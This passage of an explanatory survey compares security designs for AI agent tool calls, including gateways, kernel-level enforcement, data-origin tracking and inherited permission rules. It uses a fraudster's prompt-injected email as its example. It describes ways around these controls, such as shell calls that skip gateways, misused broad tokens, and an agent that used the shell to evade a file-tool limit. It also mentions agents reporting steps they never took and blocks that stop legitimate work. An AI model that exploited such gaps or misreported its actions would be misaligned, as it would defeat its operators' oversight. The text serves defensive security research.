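In all three designs, the tools share a set of rules and a place to apply them, but calls that don't pass through that place aren't checked. AWS promises in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* to check traffic through its gateways, but a shell command that connects directly to the database wouldn't pass through them. Aegis doesn't protect against calls made outside the libraries it modifies. According to *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the Microsoft toolkit's rules engine runs in the same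 process as the agent, so an attacker who can run code there could change the rules or skip the check.

A gateway can also approve a tool that has changed. A supplier may alter what a tool does without altering its name or arguments, so Wei and Xiong want organisations to recheck its effects with each new version. Microsoft's toolkit evaluates each call separately, so it might allow the agent to read bank details and then send an email containing them.

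Gateways that hold calls for approval also depend on people reading the requests. If the clerk sees dozens a day, "Always allow" becomes tempting. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, a program that offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only in one folder or emails only to one recipient. It asks again when a call goes beyond what the user accepted.

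In a benchmark of 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. It added 8.2 milliseconds per step. On 50 real agent sessions it did somewhat worse, missing 13 of 291 calls that crossed a limit. Fifteen of the 16 people who tried it preferred it to the usual prompts. At the company, ConLeash could have kept last month's approval of postal addresses from covering account numbers, but it asks the clerk for approval, and the managers' rule requires approval from somebody else.

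### Enforcement beneath the tools

The company could also cover shell commands by putting a check in the operating system. Several designs for agents use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that such a check is harder for a hijacked agent to tamper with because it runs outside the agent's process.

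AgentKernel, a design by Zou and colleagues, joins this kind of enforcement to checks on what a call means:

1. Fixed rules compare the call with the agent's permissions. The agent may do only what its developer, the organisation running it and the current context all allow. In symbols, S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx.
2. If the rules don't settle the matter, a language model judges whether the call fits the user's goal, and may refer it to a person.
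3. A privileged program draws up a list of the files and network addresses the tool may use, and installs the list in the kernel before the tool starts.
4. The kernel applies the list to the tool and to every program the tool starts. If one of them tries to go beyond it, the privileged program pauses it.
5. Afterwards, AgentKernel compares a record of what happened with the agent's plan, which can reveal steps that the agent reported but never took.

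The file tool and the shell would then face the same limit, so an agent couldn't use one to get around a limit on the other, as Gemini CLI's agent did. The fraudster's account number is a different problem because of the semantic gap. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) point out in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* that when traffic is encrypted, kernel checks alone can't even tell a web request that reads data from one that submits it. So AgentKernel has to catch the account number in its first two steps, before the tool encrypts it.

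In this design, every tool shares the kernel's enforcement and a common source of identities and permissions. An agent can bypass these controls if somebody has left it an old password or another direct way to reach a resource. The kernel enforcement depends on Linux, so other operating systems would need a substitute.

Zou and colleagues have not yet measured how much delay AgentKernel adds, how it affects legitimate work or how well it resists attack. They also leave open who should write each agent's limits and how to check that a tool does only what its supplier declares. The design does not meet Anderson's third requirement, because its trusted computing base includes language models that screen input and judge unclear calls. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this base is large and ask whether fixed rules could replace the model in the second step.

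*ActPlane* (2026) describes and tests a related system that enforces rules in the operating system and tells the agent why it blocked an action, so that the agent can try a permitted one. Across 361 safety tasks, the system prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it, and it increased total running time by 1.9% to 8.4%. It suits rules about single actions or sequences of actions, which made up 45% of the rules its designers collected. They recommend other tools for rules about content, which would include checking that an account number is valid.

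In another system, *ContractWarden* (2026), people write the policy. A user authorises a contract that limits an agent's access to files and its outgoing connections, and the kernel enforces it. This avoids relying on a model's judgement, but somebody has to know in advance which files a task will need.

### Tracking where data came from

In the fraudster's request, the tool and the supplier are both legitimate, and only the origin of the account number is suspicious. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system that tracks the origin of data and divides the agent's work between two models. A privileged model writes a plan using only the user's request, and a quarantined model reads untrusted material but can't call tools. An *interpreter*, ordinary software that carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every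 tool call.

If the clerk asks the agent only to enter the week's invoices, the plan might have the quarantined model extract each supplier's name, items and total. The fraudster's email can't add a step that changes an account number, because the privileged model never reads the email. If the clerk instead asks the agent to apply any changes suppliers have sent, the plan includes the update tool. But the interpreter records that the new account number came from an email, and a rule can require a second employee to approve numbers from that source.

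*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports, without giving percentages, that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of prompt injection tests, while completing a comparable share of tasks. Setting up CaMeL requires somebody to describe the format of every tool's replies in advance, because the privileged model has to write a plan for handling a reply before it has seen one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, found these descriptions necessary for reasonable performance and calls writing them a modest, one-time effort.

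*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, which gives each piece of data one label for how secret it is and another for how far the agent can trust it. Simple label tracking soon blocks too much work, because one email from a stranger makes the agent's whole conversation untrusted.

FIDES avoids much of this by storing the email in a *variable*, a named container that the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. It does this only when reading the data would change the conversation's label, so the model can still read an ordinary supplier record directly. The model can also inspect a variable if the form of the answer is restricted. For example, it might get a yes or no answer on whether the email contains an invoice, without reading the fraudster's sentences.

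In its designers' tests, ActPlane handled rule violations correctly 2.0 to 3.2 times as often as four other methods, including FIDES. This result doesn't measure how many planted instructions FIDES would stop.

AgentKernel labels each of an agent's long-term memories according to the parts of the conversation that support it, instead of giving every memory the strictest label that any part of the conversation needs. This keeps more memories usable, but an attacker who blurs the boundary between two parts could get a false memory labelled as trusted.

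In all these designs, the tools share the labels and the software that checks them. A label protects data only as long as every program that handles the data passes the label on. If a tool saves the fraudster's email as a plain file in a shared folder, another program may later read the account number with no record of where it came from. Labels also can't help much if the fraudster has taken over Hansen's real mailbox and the company's rules list that address as trusted, so the company still needs the second employee.

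### Authority from the original request

In teams of agents, a user's restrictions also get lost as agents pass work to each other. Xu and colleagues tested two defences against this in MASDRIFT. In both, a separate model first reads only the user's request and the list of tools, and writes one rule for each tool. The rule sets the tool's permitted scope and whether an agent may use it now, only after the user approves, or never.

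Before each call, a monitor scores the call's arguments as within the scope (0), uncertain (1) or outside it (2). It also scores whether the call is permitted now (0), only after approval (1) or never (2). The monitor then uses the larger score to allow the call (0), ask the user (1) or refuse (2). In the supplier-payment task, the user must approve payments first, so a call to issue a payment from the batch would score 0 for scope and 1 for permission, and the monitor would ask the user.

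The two defences differ in where they keep the rules. One stores them outside the team of agents and checks every tool call against the original version. The other passes them along with the work, and each agent may tighten them for the next agent but never loosen them.

| Result | Original rules kept outside the team | Rules passed along and narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the user had reserved | Fewer, but some remained | None |
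| Necessary calls blocked | At most 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
| Change in tasks completed | At most 4.5 percentage points | A loss of up to 36.3 points |
| Extra text for models to process | 6.6–19.3% | 16.2–42.0% |

Passing the rules along blocked so much work because the agents couldn't foresee what later agents would need and narrowed the permissions too far. AgentKernel may have the same problem, since it also requires that an agent's permissions never exceed those of the agent that started it. A fixed upper limit is sensible, but the results suggest that agents shouldn't choose how far below it to set other agents' permissions.

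The rules kept outside the team did better, but in the main tests software automatically approved every request for confirmation, so the reserved actions that remained include some that a real user might have refused. The tasks involved no attackers, but the method should still help against the fraudster's email, because the model writes the rules before any agent opens the inbox, and rules for entering invoices don't need to permit changes to account numbers.

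The agents share one set of rules for the task. Like a gateway, the monitor can't control tools that bypass it. The company would also have to combine the task's rules with its own policy, because otherwise a clerk could authorise an account change just by asking for one.

### After the gateway hands over a credential

A gateway can approve a call correctly and still lose control of what happens next. Suppose it gives the agent a token that allows updates to the supplier table for an hour. The agent can then use the token from the shell to change a hundred account numbers without any of those changes passing through the gateway. Wei and Xiong describe this loss, in which a narrow rule becomes a broad credential.

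AWS's design answers part of the objection, because the gateway itself contacts the tool, using a separate credential. But a dishonest or faulty tool could still misuse whatever access it receives. A better answer is to limit the credential to the approved action. The signed approval in the worked example covers one supplier and one number, so a thief could use it only to make the change that the colleague had approved. The database also has to check the approval, so the last check happens at the resource.

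The company can arrange this for its own database, but an outside email service may accept only a general token for sending mail. David, Guarnieri and Gervais prove that a monitor can keep an agent within its contract even if an attacker controls the model. They checked the core of the proof by computer. But the result covers only actions that pass through the monitor, not what somebody does with a general token elsewhere.

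### Rules that a model wrote

Several of these systems use language models to write policy. AgentCore Policy and Aegis can turn a plain English description into formal rules, and MASDRIFT's defence has a model write new rules for every request. A mistake in such a rule would apply to every tool that shares it.

Even a fairly accurate model could make such mistakes often. MASDRIFT's tasks offer about 11 tools on average. If a model wrote each tool's rule correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, about one in five sets of rules would contain an error. The 98% figure is illustrative, but it falls within the 97.7–99.2% accuracy range that Xu and colleagues report for telling reserved actions from required ones.

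People would also find some of these rules hard to write. David and colleagues give the example of a security firm whose agent may test all subdomains of a client's website. It is unclear from the instruction whether the agent may test a subdomain that another company hosts, or follow a link to a different site. Somebody has to decide, and David and colleagues explicitly exclude mistakes in the policy from their proof.

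The main reply is that a written rule, unlike a model's judgement during a task, stays the same until somebody changes it, so people can inspect and test it before it takes effect. AWS uses automated reasoning to look for rules that are too permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy. AWS also offers a mode that records what the rules would have decided without blocking anything. The company could run new rules this way for a month and review the differences. But a month's traffic may not contain a single fraudulent account change, and automated reasoning can't check whether the rules match what the managers meant. For the few rules that protect bank details, a manager should read the final version and write test cases for it, including one like the fraudster's email. Rules that a model writes for each new task are too many for a manager to review this way, so the company should let them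 tighten its own policy but never loosen it.

### When a correct refusal strands the user

All four designs treat a blocked action as a success. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) object in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that blocking an action may leave the user worse off. In their example, a user tells an agent to rent a flat. The agent is allowed to pay a holding deposit and send the documents the application requires. After it pays the deposit, the letting agency's agent demands a complete bank history and biometric identification. A monitor correctly stops the process. The user loses the deposit, has no completed application, and receives an error message. Without the agent, the user could have negotiated or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

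Bhatia and Neuman accept that the monitor should sit outside the model and follow fixed rules. They want it to do more when it stops a task:

- Each permission that can cost the user something should carry a remedy with it, such as authority to release money that an agent has put on hold. The remedy belongs in the token because another company's agent never sees the user's original plan.
- Before a refusal causes a loss that nobody can reverse, the system should tell the user what it has completed and what is at stake, and let the user choose.
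- The system should report whether an action follows the rules separately from its estimate of whether the user wanted it. The first has a definite answer, but the second is always uncertain, and the system should demand more confidence for actions that are harder to undo.

Bhatia and Neuman also warn that developers may put less effort into preventing mistakes if undoing them becomes easy, and therefore propose recording every reversal against the agent that caused it. They haven't measured whether developers would behave this way. A token also can't recover a forfeited deposit, and a user who is asleep can't choose between two losses. The paper's argument rests on an invented case, so it doesn't show how often correct refusals leave people stranded.

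The objection applies to the supplier file when a supplier really has changed banks. If Hansen has closed its old account and the colleague is on holiday, a refusal leaves the old number in place, and Friday's payment fails. The company can prepare for this by naming a substitute approver, holding Hansen's payment until somebody decides, and telling the clerk why it is late. AuthZEN lets a decision service add such details to a "deny".

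Letting the user override a refusal is riskier. The tenant in the example would give up their own privacy to save their own deposit, so the choice can reasonably be theirs. But if the clerk could waive the second approval to avoid a late payment, the company would bear the loss. The fraudster would only have to write that Hansen will stop deliveries unless it is paid today.
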